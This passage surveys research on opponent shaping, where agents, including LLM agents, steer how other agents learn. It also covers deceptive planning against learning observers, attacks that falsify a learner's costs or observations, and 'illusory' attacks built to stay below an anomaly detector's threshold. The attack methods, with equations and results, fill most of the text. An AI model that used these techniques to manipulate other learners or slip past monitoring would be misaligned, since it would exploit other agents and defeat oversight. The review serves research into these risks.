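Getting enough practice is a bigger obstacle for an attacker, because each lifetime needs a fresh learner and a real victim won't start again from scratch millions of times. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced M-FOS on a simple matrix game with a training budget of about 4.2 million lifetimes of 100 episodes each. The attacker therefore needs a good simulation of its victim, including how the victim learns.

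### Extortion by trial and error

In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS learned zero-determinant extortion, a strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson had described in 2012. The extortioner plays a fixed policy that ties the two players' rewards together, so the opponent can improve its own reward only by improving the extortioner's by more. A learner that follows its own gradient learns to cooperate, and most of the benefit goes to the extortioner. A learner could in principle resist by recognising that the extortioner can also change and punishing it until it does.

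Lee and colleagues reproduced M-FOS's results using the same payoffs as Foerster and colleagues' LOLA tests. M-FOS averaged −0.48 a round and the naive learner −2.17, close to the original results of −0.51 and −2.14. M-FOS left the learner worse off than mutual defection would have, whereas LOLA had left it better off and earned only −1.28 itself. M-FOS also learned to exploit LOLA.

### Remembering the whole lifetime

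For larger games, M-FOS uses one network to play within an episode and another to direct it between episodes. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, argue that one network is enough if it has the right memory. A shaper needs the history of the current episode to carry out strategies like tit-for-tat, and the context, a record of earlier episodes, to track how the learner is changing.

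Their method, SHAPER, keeps both in the memory of a single recurrent network and clears that memory only when the lifetime ends. *Leading the Pack* (2023) describes the resulting update schedule. After each episode, the learner updates its weights, while the shaper only adds the games to its memory. The shaper updates its own weights after the last episode.

Memory matters in rock-paper-scissors, for example, because a shaper without it must play the same policy for the whole lifetime. The learner will find the best reply to any predictable policy, so the shaper can do no better than choose all three actions with equal probability, which gains nothing. A shaper with memory can respond when the learner changes its policy.

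A learner typically updates on a batch of games played in parallel, but each copy of the shaper's memory records only one of them. Khan and colleagues therefore averaged the memories across the batch, so that each copy reflected all the games behind the learner's update. Averaging helped M-FOS in some games, though SHAPER usually did well without it.

The table gives average rewards per episode against naive learners. Two of the games are grid-world versions of the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, where cooperating or defecting takes a sequence of moves. Evolution strategies test random variations of a network's weights and shift the weights towards the variations that score best. The Good Shepherd is a simpler shaper whose policy stays fixed throughout a lifetime.

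| Shaper | Coin Game | Grid prisoner's dilemma: shaper | Grid prisoner's dilemma: learner | Grid matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 4.63 | 22.44 | 21.49 | 0.14 |
| M-FOS, evolution strategies | 3.13 | 15.49 | 23.88 | 0.11 |
| M-FOS, reinforcement learning | 0.94 | 7.42 | 7.28 | 0.04 |
| Good Shepherd | 5.44 | 16.16 | 24.35 | 0.00 |

The Good Shepherd gained nothing in matching pennies, as the rock-paper-scissors argument predicts, but it scored highest in the Coin Game. Khan and colleagues conclude that the Coin Game, a standard test, is too easy because simple strategies are enough to shape a learner there. In the grid prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners earned between 5.6 and 7 each, while SHAPER and the learner it shaped both earned more than 21.

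Meulemans and colleagues introduced COALA-PG in 2025. It also acts on only its own history, but it trains a sequence model with a policy gradient, whereas SHAPER uses evolution strategies. No code was available, so Lee and colleagues reimplemented it. Their version learned to shape naive learners faster than the original, but it did not reproduce the original's results from training against a mixed pool of opponents.

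### An adversary that only adds a message

M-FOS and SHAPER play against the learner directly. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023) investigated how little contact an adversary needs. Their adversary can only append a message $m=f_\phi(s)$ to the victim's observation of state $s$. The victim still sees the true state, and the message doesn't affect its rewards or the environment's dynamics. The adversary can't see the victim's actions or weights. A real-world counterpart would be someone who rents an interactive billboard that appears in the background of a self-driving car's training data.

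The training algorithm, ACT, works as follows:

1. Choose a sign $c$: −1 for an adversary that should harm the victim, or +1 for an ally that should help it.
2. Give the message function random parameters $\phi$.
3. Make many noisy copies, $\phi_n=\phi+\sigma\epsilon_n$, where $\epsilon_n$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its size.
4. For each copy, create a new victim and train it from scratch. At every step the victim sees the state and the message, acts and collects a reward. PPO updates it after each episode, while the message function stays the same.
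5. Score each copy by $c$ times the victim's average reward over the whole training run.
6. Move $\phi$ towards the copies that scored well, then return to step 3.

The last step uses the evolution strategies estimate

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{J}(\phi+\sigma\epsilon)\big]=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\mathcal{J}(\phi+\sigma\epsilon)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{J}$ is the score. The estimate requires only the final scores, so it doesn't matter that thousands of victim updates lie between a message and its effect.

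To the victim, ACT is a fixed attack because the same state always produces the same message. It is also learning-aware, because the outer loop selects messages for their effect on the victim's entire learning process.

Lu and colleagues prove that this adversary cannot influence a victim that stores its policy as a table and starts with the same policy for every message. Each state always appears with the same message, so the message only relabels the table's entries, and updating one entry does not change the others. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so an update for one state can worsen its behaviour in another. The adversary can influence the victim only through this interference. They also prove that any victim guaranteed to reach an optimal policy will still reach one, although the messages may slow it down.

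The experiments used three simple control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum and reaching for a target with a robot arm) and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. Victims that trained with the adversary did far worse than victims that received random messages or zeros. In the pole-balancing task, Lu and colleagues measured the updates that victims would make from different parts of an episode. Updates from the early part conflicted with those from the end when victims trained with the adversary, but reinforced them when victims trained with an ally. Victims with an ally also learned faster than those without help.

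Lu and colleagues also tried a co-adapting adversary that used the same message channel but kept updating by reinforcement learning as the victim trained. Unlike ACT, it could randomise its messages and train against the victim's current policy, but it did less harm, and the victim eventually learned to ignore the channel. Constant updating gave it no advantage because it optimised only against the victim's current policy, without accounting for how that policy would change.

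### Training a victim to obey messages

ACT can also prepare a victim for later control. One message function acts while the victim trains and a second acts afterwards, with evolution strategies optimising the two together. In the robot-arm task, the victim learns to reach for a blue circle, and the adversary's goal is to be able to send the arm to a yellow one. The second function gets one attempt against a victim it has not encountered before, without access to that victim's weights.

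The adversary still did nearly as well as an agent that controlled the arm directly. A comparison of trained victims suggests why. Lu and colleagues trained ten pendulum victims with the learned messages and ten with random ones. The victims trained with learned messages all responded strongly to the channel and in almost the same way, so the adversary could predict a new victim's reactions without studying it. Random messages prepared victims much less well. In the robot-arm task, victims trained with them remained partly uncontrollable even when the attacker could practise against the finished victim.

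The tasks were small, so the experiments needed little computing. In the pole-balancing task, the algorithm trained 8.4 million victims in two hours on four GPUs, and the longest experiment took 20 hours. As with M-FOS, the attacker has to simulate the victim's training. The main tests used new victims of the same kind the adversary had trained against.

Lu and colleagues recommend removing, before training, inputs that outsiders could control. Such inputs are hard to find automatically because ACT's messages depend on the state and so carry real information about it. Detecting unusual inputs might catch the second function's messages, but the first function's messages are part of the data the victim learns from.

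### Language models that shape each other

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapts SHAPER to language models. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have no recurrent memory to carry from one episode to the next, so the paper's method, ShapeLLM, writes the memory into the prompt. The prompt gives the shaper the last round's moves and a running count of every outcome, such as how often both players cooperated.

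Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and each move was a single token, such as C for cooperate. A trial had five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. The victim updated its weights with PPO after every episode, but the shaper updated only after the trial. After training, each pair played 100 more games. The table shows average rewards per round over five training runs (ten for ordinary learners in Chicken).

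| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets nothing. The victim was therefore cooperating almost every time while the shaper defected, which is worse for the victim than any extortion strategy or tit-for-tat. To reach this point, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the victim cooperating, and finally reduced it again. In Chicken, each driver prefers to go straight while the other swerves, but both lose 5 if they crash. Early in training, the shaper swerved less and less, and the victim learned to swerve.

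Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the extra information in the prompt alone explained these gains. An ordinary learner given a count of the outcomes in the current episode gained no advantage in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken it earned 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38, but it earned only 1.00 to the opponent's 3.00 after they changed the tokens for the opponent's moves, which also changed the opponent's initial habits. ShapeLLM won against that opponent and against others whose initial tendency to cooperate, show heads or swerve ranged from about 25% to 75%.

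The researchers tuned the shaper separately for each game and sometimes for each opponent. In matching pennies they also cut the ordinary learner's step size to a tenth, because the learner otherwise settled on predictable play. The games are tiny, the players can't talk, and the only model tested has about two billion parameters. More importantly, the victim retrains on its games with the adversary, so the result suggests a risk for language models that keep training on their interactions with other agents, but it isn't evidence about steering a model whose weights are frozen.

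### Learning the update rule itself

In all of these shapers, the network that adapts to the learner also plays the game or chooses the shaper's policy outright. Lee and colleagues separated these roles in DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), which starts each lifetime with a random policy and learns a rule for improving it.

As in the LOLA experiments, a policy in the matrix games has five parts, one for each situation a player can face. After every 20-round match, the rule processes each part separately. Its inputs are how often the situation arose, how often the opponent then played each action, the agent's own probability of each action and the agent's average reward. A recurrent network combines these inputs with its memory of earlier matches and the agent's own payoff table. The rule has no access to the opponent's policy, weights, payoffs or learning rule.

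Its output for situation $s$ is a number $y_s$ between −1 and 1, which it adds to the log-odds $d_s$ of the first action:

$$d_s\leftarrow d_s+y_s,\qquad \pi(\text{first action}\mid s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d_s}}$$

If the agent cooperates half the time in some situation, raising the log-odds of cooperation by nearly 1 increases this to about 73%. A second small network, which holds the policy, then adjusts its weights to match the new log-odds.

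Training tunes the rule's parameters $\eta$ to raise the agent's average reward over lifetimes of 100 matches. Differentiating through 100 updates by two players who respond to each other would make the gradient explode. Lee and colleagues used a likelihood-ratio gradient instead, the same idea as an ordinary policy gradient. They added random noise to the rule's output after match $k$, giving $\tilde y_k=y_k+0.3\,\xi_k$, and then estimated the gradient from

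$$(G_k-b_k)\,\nabla_\eta\log p_\eta(\tilde y_k)$$

Here $G_k$ is the weighted reward from all later matches, and $p_\eta$ is the probability density of the noisy output. They ran four lifetimes with the same opponent and starting policies, and set the baseline $b_k$ for each lifetime to the average of the later rewards in the other three. If a noisy change leads to more later reward than the baseline, the rule becomes more likely to make similar changes. This calculation does not differentiate through the game or the opponent's learning.

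### A policy that has to keep changing

In deployment, the rule stays fixed but continues to update the policy. Lee and colleagues tested DUOS against a naive learner in a prisoner's dilemma. Players score 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. Both players began by cooperating in about half the rounds. By the fiftieth match, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%.

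A fixed extortion strategy can also teach a learner to cooperate. To control for this, Lee and colleagues froze the policy that DUOS had reached by match 50 and played it from the first match against the same learners.

| Result | DUOS keeps updating | Final DUOS policy throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's cooperation in the last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's reward per round in the last match | 4.39 | 1.37 |
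| DUOS's reward per round over the lifetime | 3.96 | 1.42 |
| Learner's reward per round over the lifetime | 0.90 | 1.15 |

The final policy exploits a cooperative learner but can't make a learner cooperate, which DUOS's earlier policies had to do first. An evaluator who captured DUOS at the end of a match and tested the frozen copy against new learners would badly underestimate it. The control doesn't show how much DUOS depends on reacting to the individual learner. A recorded sequence of its policies might also work against a different learner, but testing that would need another experiment.

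The learner earned 0.90 a round, less than the minimum of 1 it would have earned by always defecting instead of learning, whatever DUOS did. It also learned faster than any learner DUOS had met in training, so the rule did not depend on one particular step size.

### Training the rule against exploiters

A rule that exploits others may itself be exploitable. Lee and colleagues therefore added six rounds of training based on PSRO, a method that adds new opponents to a growing population. In each round, they froze the rule and trained an exploiter against it. The exploiter could see DUOS's current policy before choosing its own. They then trained the rule against a mixture that included the exploiters found so far.

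To measure the effect, they trained new exploiters against the rule from before and after these rounds. In matching pennies, the exploiter's average gain fell from 0.376 to 0.144 points a round, and it fell in all ten runs. Since each round pays 1 or −1, this is roughly a drop from winning 69% of rounds to winning 57%. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploitability fell only from 0.106 to 0.078, which could easily be chance, and two of the five runs did not improve.

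Training against exploiters also helped against other shapers in matching pennies. DUOS lost to SHAPER by 0.09 a round before this training and beat it by 0.02 afterward. But the remaining weakness of 0.144 is still well above zero, and another exploiter with more training might find a larger one.

### When shapers meet

Lee and colleagues entered DUOS in tournaments against other shapers and naive learners, and it had the best average score across five games. It came first in the prisoner's dilemma even though it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings, because the ranking counted total reward, not wins.

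Most shapers learn by playing against naive learners, and they can do very badly against each other. In the tournament's version of Chicken, each player gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. M-FOS scored 3.91 a round against a naive learner, which had learned to swerve. When M-FOS played SHAPER, M-FOS scored 0.06 and SHAPER 0.26, because both kept driving straight, which works only against an opponent that swerves. DUOS, using the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, didn't swerve either and scored 0.11 against M-FOS.

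A version of DUOS trained on Chicken itself did yield. In a tournament without SHAPER, this raised its average score from 1.81 to 2.11, since refusing to yield to a stubborn opponent only produces crashes. But its exploitability also rose, from 0.02 to 0.89, and in their matches M-FOS scored about 3.87 a round while DUOS scored 0.98.

DUOS did not learn to shape in the Coin Game. The game has too many situations for a separate adjustment to each, so Lee and colleagues limited the rule to multiplying the ordinary policy gradient by a number between −1 and 1, depending on which coins the players had last collected. The learned multipliers were all between 0.99 and 1.00, which amounts to ordinary learning. DUOS came third of five, behind SHAPER and M-FOS, and lost to both head-to-head.

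The rankings also depend on how well Lee and colleagues rebuilt the competing methods. They excluded LOQA and Advantage Alignment because they couldn't reliably reproduce the published results. Reciprocator passed its prisoner's dilemma check with the released code but not with the formula in its paper. SHAPER fell slightly short of the pass mark in the prisoner's dilemma, while M-FOS did better in the Coin Game than in its published results. Adding SHAPER to the Chicken tournament moved DUOS from first to third.

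### Steering towards cooperation

The same training can produce cooperative agents if it includes the right opponents. Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS against naive learners, then gradually replaced them with another M-FOS agent, because starting with two M-FOS agents would have made the outcome depend heavily on their initial policies. The two agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. When Lee and colleagues reproduced the experiment, the agents earned 2.99 a round, where mutual cooperation earns 3, but only one of three runs in the Coin Game passed their check.

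DUOS played against copies of itself for 40% of its initial training, and both copies received the average of their two rewards. Two copies then cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over a lifetime and in 99.8% by the end. Copies from different training runs cooperated at similar rates. Yet DUOS left a naive learner worse off than constant defection would have, so testing it against itself would not show how it treats a simpler learner.

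Garcia Segura and colleagues got language models to cooperate in Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each settle for a hare. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged 1.30 a round, and 90% of them settled on hares. When one player was a shaper, both players averaged 3.96 out of a possible 4. In a modified prisoner's dilemma, they doubled the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation to 6 and left the other player's payoffs unchanged. The shaper led its opponent to cooperate, and the opponent's average reward rose from 1.00 to 2.86.

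## Deceptive agents facing an observer that learns, 2017–2026

Shapers change how another player plays, whereas research on deceptive planning studies an agent facing an observer that makes no moves in the game. The observer watches the agent travel and tries to infer its destination, while the agent tries to get there before the observer works it out. For most of this period, researchers assumed that the observer's way of guessing never changed.

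### Hiding the true goal and suggesting a false one

The military writers J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley divided deception into dissimulation, which hides what is true, and simulation, which shows something false. Masters and Sardina's *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017) turned both into properties measurable on a map. In their example, a convoy takes a VIP to one of five destinations while an observer waits to send an assassin to the right one.

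Their observer expects travellers to take cheap routes. For each possible goal $g$, it compares the lowest cost of reaching $g$ from the agent's current position $n$ with the lowest cost from the start $s$:

$$C(n,g)-C(s,g)$$

The lower this difference, the more probable the goal. A step is truthful if the real goal is more probable than every other goal, and deceptive otherwise. A tie hides the real goal, so it counts as dissimulation. If a false goal is more probable than the real one, the step is also simulation. The last deceptive point is the final deceptive step on a route, after which the observer's best guess is correct until the agent arrives.

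The map limits how late that point can come. Let $a$ be the cost from the start to the real goal, $b$ the cost from the start to a false goal, and $c$ the cost between the two goals. Masters and Sardina show that the false goal can't hide the real one once the agent is closer to it than

$$\frac{c+a-b}{2}$$

With several false goals, the smallest of these values sets the limit.

Suppose an agent moves north, south, east or west on an open grid, and each step counts as 1. Its real goal, A, is six cells north and six cells east of the start. The false goals are B, ten cells north, and C, ten cells east. For either false goal, $a=12$, $b=10$ and $c=10$, so the limit is 6. The agent can reach this limit by going six cells north before turning east. At the corner it is six steps closer to both A and B, so the two are tied. The next step, east, reveals the real goal. The whole route takes 12 steps,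 the minimum for reaching A, so the deception adds no steps.

Deception usually makes an agent less efficient. Masters and Sardina tested 50 problems on video-game maps, each with four possible goals. The shortest paths had an average length of 216. Walking to a false goal first raised the average to 375, but a search that rejected truthful steps up to a certain point found routes averaging 249, only 15% longer than the shortest. Those routes were deceptive at every checkpoint before that point.

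Both figures apply to a naive observer, one who doesn't expect to be deceived. Masters and Sardina acknowledged that an observer who saw the agent several times might adapt.

### A reward that depends on beliefs

Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Deception in Optimal Control*, gave a more general definition. Their agent's reward depends on its state and action and also on what the observer believes. In their example, robbers head for one of several banks while the police try to guess which. If $B$ is the bank the police currently believe in, the robbers' reward is

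$$L(s,B)=\begin{cases}L^+>0 & \text{at the true target, if } B \text{ is another bank}\\ L^-<0 & \text{at the true target, if } B \text{ is the true target}\\ 0 & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

Ornik and Topcu call this a belief-induced reward. If the observer updates its beliefs by a known rule, the agent can treat them as part of the environment's state and plan as usual. Attackers who trained against a frozen victim used the same simplification. It is harder to apply when the agent doesn't know what the observer believes, how those beliefs change, or how the observer will act on them.

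### Turning Q-values into an observer's guess

Planning by distance requires a map. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, replaced distances with Q-values, which reinforcement learning can estimate. A Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. Their ambiguity model starts with one set of Q-values for each possible goal $i$ and adds up how far the agent's moves so far, $o$, have fallen short of the best moves for that goal:

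$$\Delta_i(o)=\sum_{(s,a)\in o}\Big(Q_i(s,a)-\max_{a'}Q_i(s,a')\Big)$$

The sum is zero if every move was ideal for goal $i$, and negative otherwise. If all goals were equally likely at the start, the observer's probability for goal $i$ is

$$P(i\mid o)=\frac{e^{\Delta_i(o)}}{\sum_j e^{\Delta_j(o)}}$$

In the grid above, without discounting, each step away from a goal adds −2 to that goal's sum, because it uses one step and requires another to undo it.

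| Moves so far | Sums for A, B and C | Probability of A (real) | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 north | 0, 0, −2 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| 1 north, 1 east | 0, −2, −2 | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 north | 0, 0, −4 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 6 north | 0, 0, −12 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 6 north, 1 east | 0, −2, −12 | 88% | 12% | 0% |

The ambiguity model considers only actions that make progress towards the real goal and picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all goals are equally probable. After one step north, another step north leaves 1.07 bits of entropy and a step east leaves 0.96, so the agent continues north. The model also drops false goals that have become implausible. Without this pruning, the agent may zigzag, trying to keep every goal plausible.

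Liu and colleagues tested the ambiguity model on path planning and on Pac-Man maps. On average, the observer rated an honest agent's real goal 24 percentage points more likely than the leading false goal. The ambiguity model reduced this lead modestly, to 16 points. A second model, which mixed in deliberately irrational moves, reduced it to about one point in its strongest setting, but some of its routes were over four times as long as necessary.

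Liu and colleagues also showed partial routes to 69 people, who knew that the agent might be hiding its destination. The deceptive agents misled them too, although people were worse than the algorithm at guessing the destination even when the agent was honest. With three goals and three-quarters of the route visible, people guessed better against the ambiguity model than against the honest agent by under three points, a difference the researchers attributed to noise.

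The ambiguity model needs reliable Q-values in the unusual states that a deceptive route passes through. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found that the model fails when agents learn Q-values by trial and error, because they explore the wrong states. Lewis and Miller's version, DEAM, follows the deceptive policy during training, so it explores the states that policy will visit.

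### When the observer keeps records

The 50% in the table is right only for an observer that expects honest travellers. Suppose the agent goes to A every day by the same route, six steps north and then east. A second observer ignores distances and counts the destinations of past trips that began northwards, starting with one imaginary trip to each goal. After ten days, it gives A a probability of 11/13, or about 85%, as soon as the agent sets off. The route would stay ambiguous only if the observer also saw as many trips to B begin northwards.

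A fixed deceptive policy, like other fixed attacks, is therefore vulnerable to an observer that retrains. Most planners were not designed for such an observer. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) notes that optimisation-based methods typically produce a single route for one agent in an unchanging environment.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, made the repeated version a task in its own right. Each episode goes as follows:

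1. The agent travels to its true goal $G^*$.
2. The observer sees only the first part of the route, between 40% and 60% of it in the experiments, and gives a probability for each goal.
3. The agent receives those probabilities.
4. The observer receives the whole route and the true goal, and takes a gradient step to make the true goal more probable next time.

The obvious response is for the agent to include the observer's prediction in its reward and update its policy after every episode. This makes it a short-sighted co-adapting adversary. Cao and colleagues argue that such an agent always lags behind, because it adapts to the observer as it was when it made its last prediction, and by the next episode the observer has learned from the agent's last route.

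### Deceptive Meta Planning

Their alternative, Deceptive Meta Planning or DeMP, adds an outer loop. Let $\theta_k$ be the agent's parameters in episode $k$ of a block, and $P_k(G^*)$ the probability that the observer gave to the true goal. The agent's return is

$$R_k=\sum_t r_{\text{env}}(s_t,a_t)+\big(1-P_k(G^*)\big)\,r(G^*)$$

The first part rewards reaching the goal and charges for each step. The second is a bonus that shrinks as the observer becomes more confident in the right answer. The loss is

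$$\mathcal L_k(\theta)=-\mathbb E[R_k]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(O_k\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big)$$

where $O_k$ is the observer's full set of probabilities and $\lambda$ is a weight. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are identical. The two deceptive terms pull in slightly different directions. With five goals, the KL penalty is smallest when each has a probability of 20%, while the bonus is largest when the true goal has none.

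After each episode the agent takes an ordinary gradient step:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\alpha\nabla\mathcal L_k(\theta_k)$$

After every $M$ episodes, with $M=2$ in the main experiments, the outer loop changes the starting parameters to reduce the loss after adaptation:

$$\theta_0\leftarrow\theta_0-\beta\,\nabla_{\theta_0}\mathcal L_M\big(\theta_M(\theta_0)\big)$$

The next block starts from the new $\theta_0$. The step sizes are $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.0001$. The method has the same structure as MAML, except that all the adaptation is against one changing observer instead of across separate tasks.

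Cao and colleagues claim that the outer loop anticipates how the observer will learn. Their proof takes $M=1$ and writes $\phi_1$ for the observer's parameters after its update. Since the observer learns from a route that $\theta_0$ produced, the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_{\theta_1}\mathcal L\cdot\frac{d\theta_1}{d\theta_0}\;+\;\nabla_{\phi_1}\mathcal L\cdot\frac{d\phi_1}{d\theta_0}$$

The second part, the anticipation term, plays the same role as the peer-learning part of Meta-MAPG's gradient and would make DeMP a learning-aware adversary. But the meta-update that Cao and colleagues give for the algorithm contains only the first part. Their implementation also ignores how $\theta_M$ depends on $\theta_0$, so it moves the starting parameters in whatever direction would improve the adapted ones. The experiments therefore did not test the method described in the theorem, and their results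 can't show that anticipation works.

### How DeMP performed

The experiments used grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 cells with obstacles and five possible goals. The observer was an LSTM, a recurrent network, already trained to recognise goals from honest shortest paths. Each run lasted 400 episodes, and Cao and colleagues repeated every experiment 100 times. They compared DeMP with an honest agent, the ambiguity model, DEAM and the purely reactive agent. The reactive agent had the same learning algorithm and starting parameters as DeMP but no outer loop.

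The ambiguity model deceived the observer at first, because the observer had never seen a deceptive route, but the observer soon learned its habits. The reactive agent's routes stayed much alike, and its goal also became easier to predict over time. DeMP's routes kept changing and were slightly longer than the others', and the observer gave DeMP's true goal the lowest probability throughout the 400 episodes.

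For the pursuit test, Cao and colleagues added pirates that headed for whichever goal the observer considered most likely. They froze copies of the agents and observers after 50, 200 and 400 episodes and ran 100 trials with each pair. DeMP had the lowest capture rate at every stage, but the rate rose with training for every method, so the outer loop slowed the observer's progress but did not stop it.

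With a meta-update after every episode ($M=1$), DeMP did about as badly as the reactive agent, even though Cao and colleagues derived the anticipation term for this case. Intermediate values of $M$ worked best, and very large ones delayed the updates too much. In the algorithm as printed, $M=1$ also means that the agent returns to its starting parameters before every episode and never plays an adapted policy. Varying $M$ therefore changes more than the amount of feedback behind each meta-update.

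The paper gives two accounts of how the agent starts. In one, it first imitates about 10,000 routes produced by the ambiguity model. In the other, DeMP and the reactive agent both start out honest. The comparison between DeMP and the reactive agent is fair either way, but the early comparison with the ambiguity model depends on which account is right.

It is also unclear how often the goal changed. According to one sentence, the true goal changed every episode, but according to another, the start and goal were chosen once per experiment. The second account fits better because the agent's network receives only the agent's coordinates. If the goal stayed the same throughout a run, an observer could have been right every time after the first episode by naming the previous destination and ignoring the route. In that case, the LSTM observer was not a demanding opponent, since it failed to learn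 this strategy.

Outside a grid world, the agent would also lack its main source of information, the observer's probabilities after each trip. The driver of a cash truck, for example, may learn only whether a gang watching the truck attacked, and can infer much less from that about what the gang has worked out.

### Falsifying what a learner is told

A deceiver can also corrupt the learner's information directly. Before DeMP, Huang and Zhu studied this kind of attack in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (2019). Their attacker intercepts the costs, or negative rewards, that an agent learns from and replaces them with false ones. They call the attack stealthy if the same action in the same state always produces the same false cost. The agent then can't detect the attack by looking for inconsistent costs, but it could still notice if it knew some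 of the true ones.

The victim uses Q-learning, which estimates Q-values from experience. Huang and Zhu prove that under a stealthy attack with bounded costs it still converges, but to the Q-values of the false problem. If $c$ and $\tilde c$ are the true and false costs and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the two sets of Q-values satisfy

$$\|\tilde Q-Q\|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\|\tilde c-c\|$$

Small lies therefore cause limited errors, though with $\gamma=0.9$ the error can be ten times as large as the lie. The bound also gives a safe region around the true costs within which no falsified costs can produce the attacker's chosen policy.

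To teach the victim a target policy, the attacker must make every departure from it look more expensive. Let $\tilde V(i)$ be the total discounted false cost of following the target policy from state $i$. For every other action $a$, the false costs must satisfy

$$\tilde c(i,a)+\gamma\sum_j p(j\mid i,a)\,\tilde V(j)>\tilde V(i)$$

In a problem with one state and two actions that cost 1 and 2, an attacker who wants the victim to prefer the second action must make its false cost the lower of the two. Changing each cost by just over 0.5 is enough. With $\gamma=0.9$, Huang and Zhu's bound guarantees safety only for changes below 0.05, so the bound can be far smaller than the change an attack needs. In some larger problems, an attacker who can falsify costs in only some of the states can still teach the victim any policy, whatever the true costs in the other states.

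Like the messages in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, the false costs stay fixed while the victim learns, and the attacker chooses them based on what they will lead the victim to learn. To find the smallest change to the costs that works, the attacker must know the true costs and how the environment responds to each action.

### Attacks that stay within the statistics

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, addressed detection directly. Their attacker falsifies the observations of a frozen victim, as in the earlier attacks on simulated robots, but the victim also checks whether its observations look normal. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of the victim's observations and actions without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ the distribution under attack policy $\nu$. The attacker solves

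$$\min_\nu\ \mathbb E_\nu[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu)\le\epsilon$$

where $R$ is the victim's return. Older methods limit how far each observation may move. This one limits how much statistical evidence the victim's history provides.

A perfect illusory attack has a divergence of zero. Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate it with a one-step problem that starts in the first of two states with probability 1/3 and in the second with probability 2/3. An attacker that always reports the wrong state cuts the victim's expected return from 1 to 0, but the victim sees the first state two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. A perfect attacker lies whenever the first state occurs and half the time when the second does. The victim then sees the first state one-third of the time, as it would without an attack, and its expected return is 1/6.

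In longer tasks, a perfect attacker shows the victim a false starting state. It then simulates what would follow from that state given the victim's actions, so the victim sees a consistent world that differs from the one it is acting in.

The experiments used four control tasks and a detector set to raise false alarms 3% of the time. The detector caught older attacks almost every time and illusory attacks only rarely. The older attacks did more damage without detection, but they achieved almost nothing when episodes with an alarm counted as failures for the attacker. Ten people watching videos of two of the tasks spotted the older attacks easily, but their answers did not reliably distinguish illusory attacks from normal behaviour. With only ten people, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

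The detector had trained only on normal episodes and did not learn from the attacks. Learning wouldn't help against a perfect attack, because the victim's observations and actions contain no evidence of it. The detector would need another source of evidence, such as a sensor that the attacker can't reach. An imperfect attack's divergence adds up over independent episodes. With $\epsilon=0.01$ per episode, the total can reach 1 after 100 episodes, so an observer with a long enough record may detect an attack that it would miss in a single episode.

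### Whether to call it deception

According to Liu and colleagues, psychologists broadly agree that deception means fostering or maintaining a false belief in someone's mind. An LSTM may have no beliefs, and DeMP's policy network receives only coordinates, so it has no information about what the observer predicts during a trip. Even with a human observer, ambiguity may not count as deception, because someone who thinks that A and B are equally likely is uncertain but has not been led to believe anything false. Masters and Sardina note that some researchers prefer the term "privacy protection", which suits a VIP avoiding an assassin.

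Ornik and Topcu define deception most broadly, as any use of knowledge about the observer's beliefs, or about how those beliefs affect the agent's reward, to choose a better policy. Taken literally, this includes an agent that makes its intentions obvious because it gets more reward when people understand it.

The argument for calling this behavior deception is based on what it does. Bell and Whaley defined deception as "the distortion of perceived reality", which doesn't require the deceiver to have any particular state of mind. Liu and colleagues argue that computer science had to widen the psychologists' definition because machines lack beliefs and because deception sometimes benefits the deceived. Their agents also misled real people, who do have beliefs, and DeMP's bonus grows as the observer moves away from the truth.

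The functional sense of deception is defensible if authors say whether they mean hiding or misleading. False costs and false observations fit the ordinary meaning best, since the attacker supplies false information. Choosing a route that makes two destinations look equally likely is closer to keeping a secret.

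## Retraining the victim against the adversary, 2017–2026

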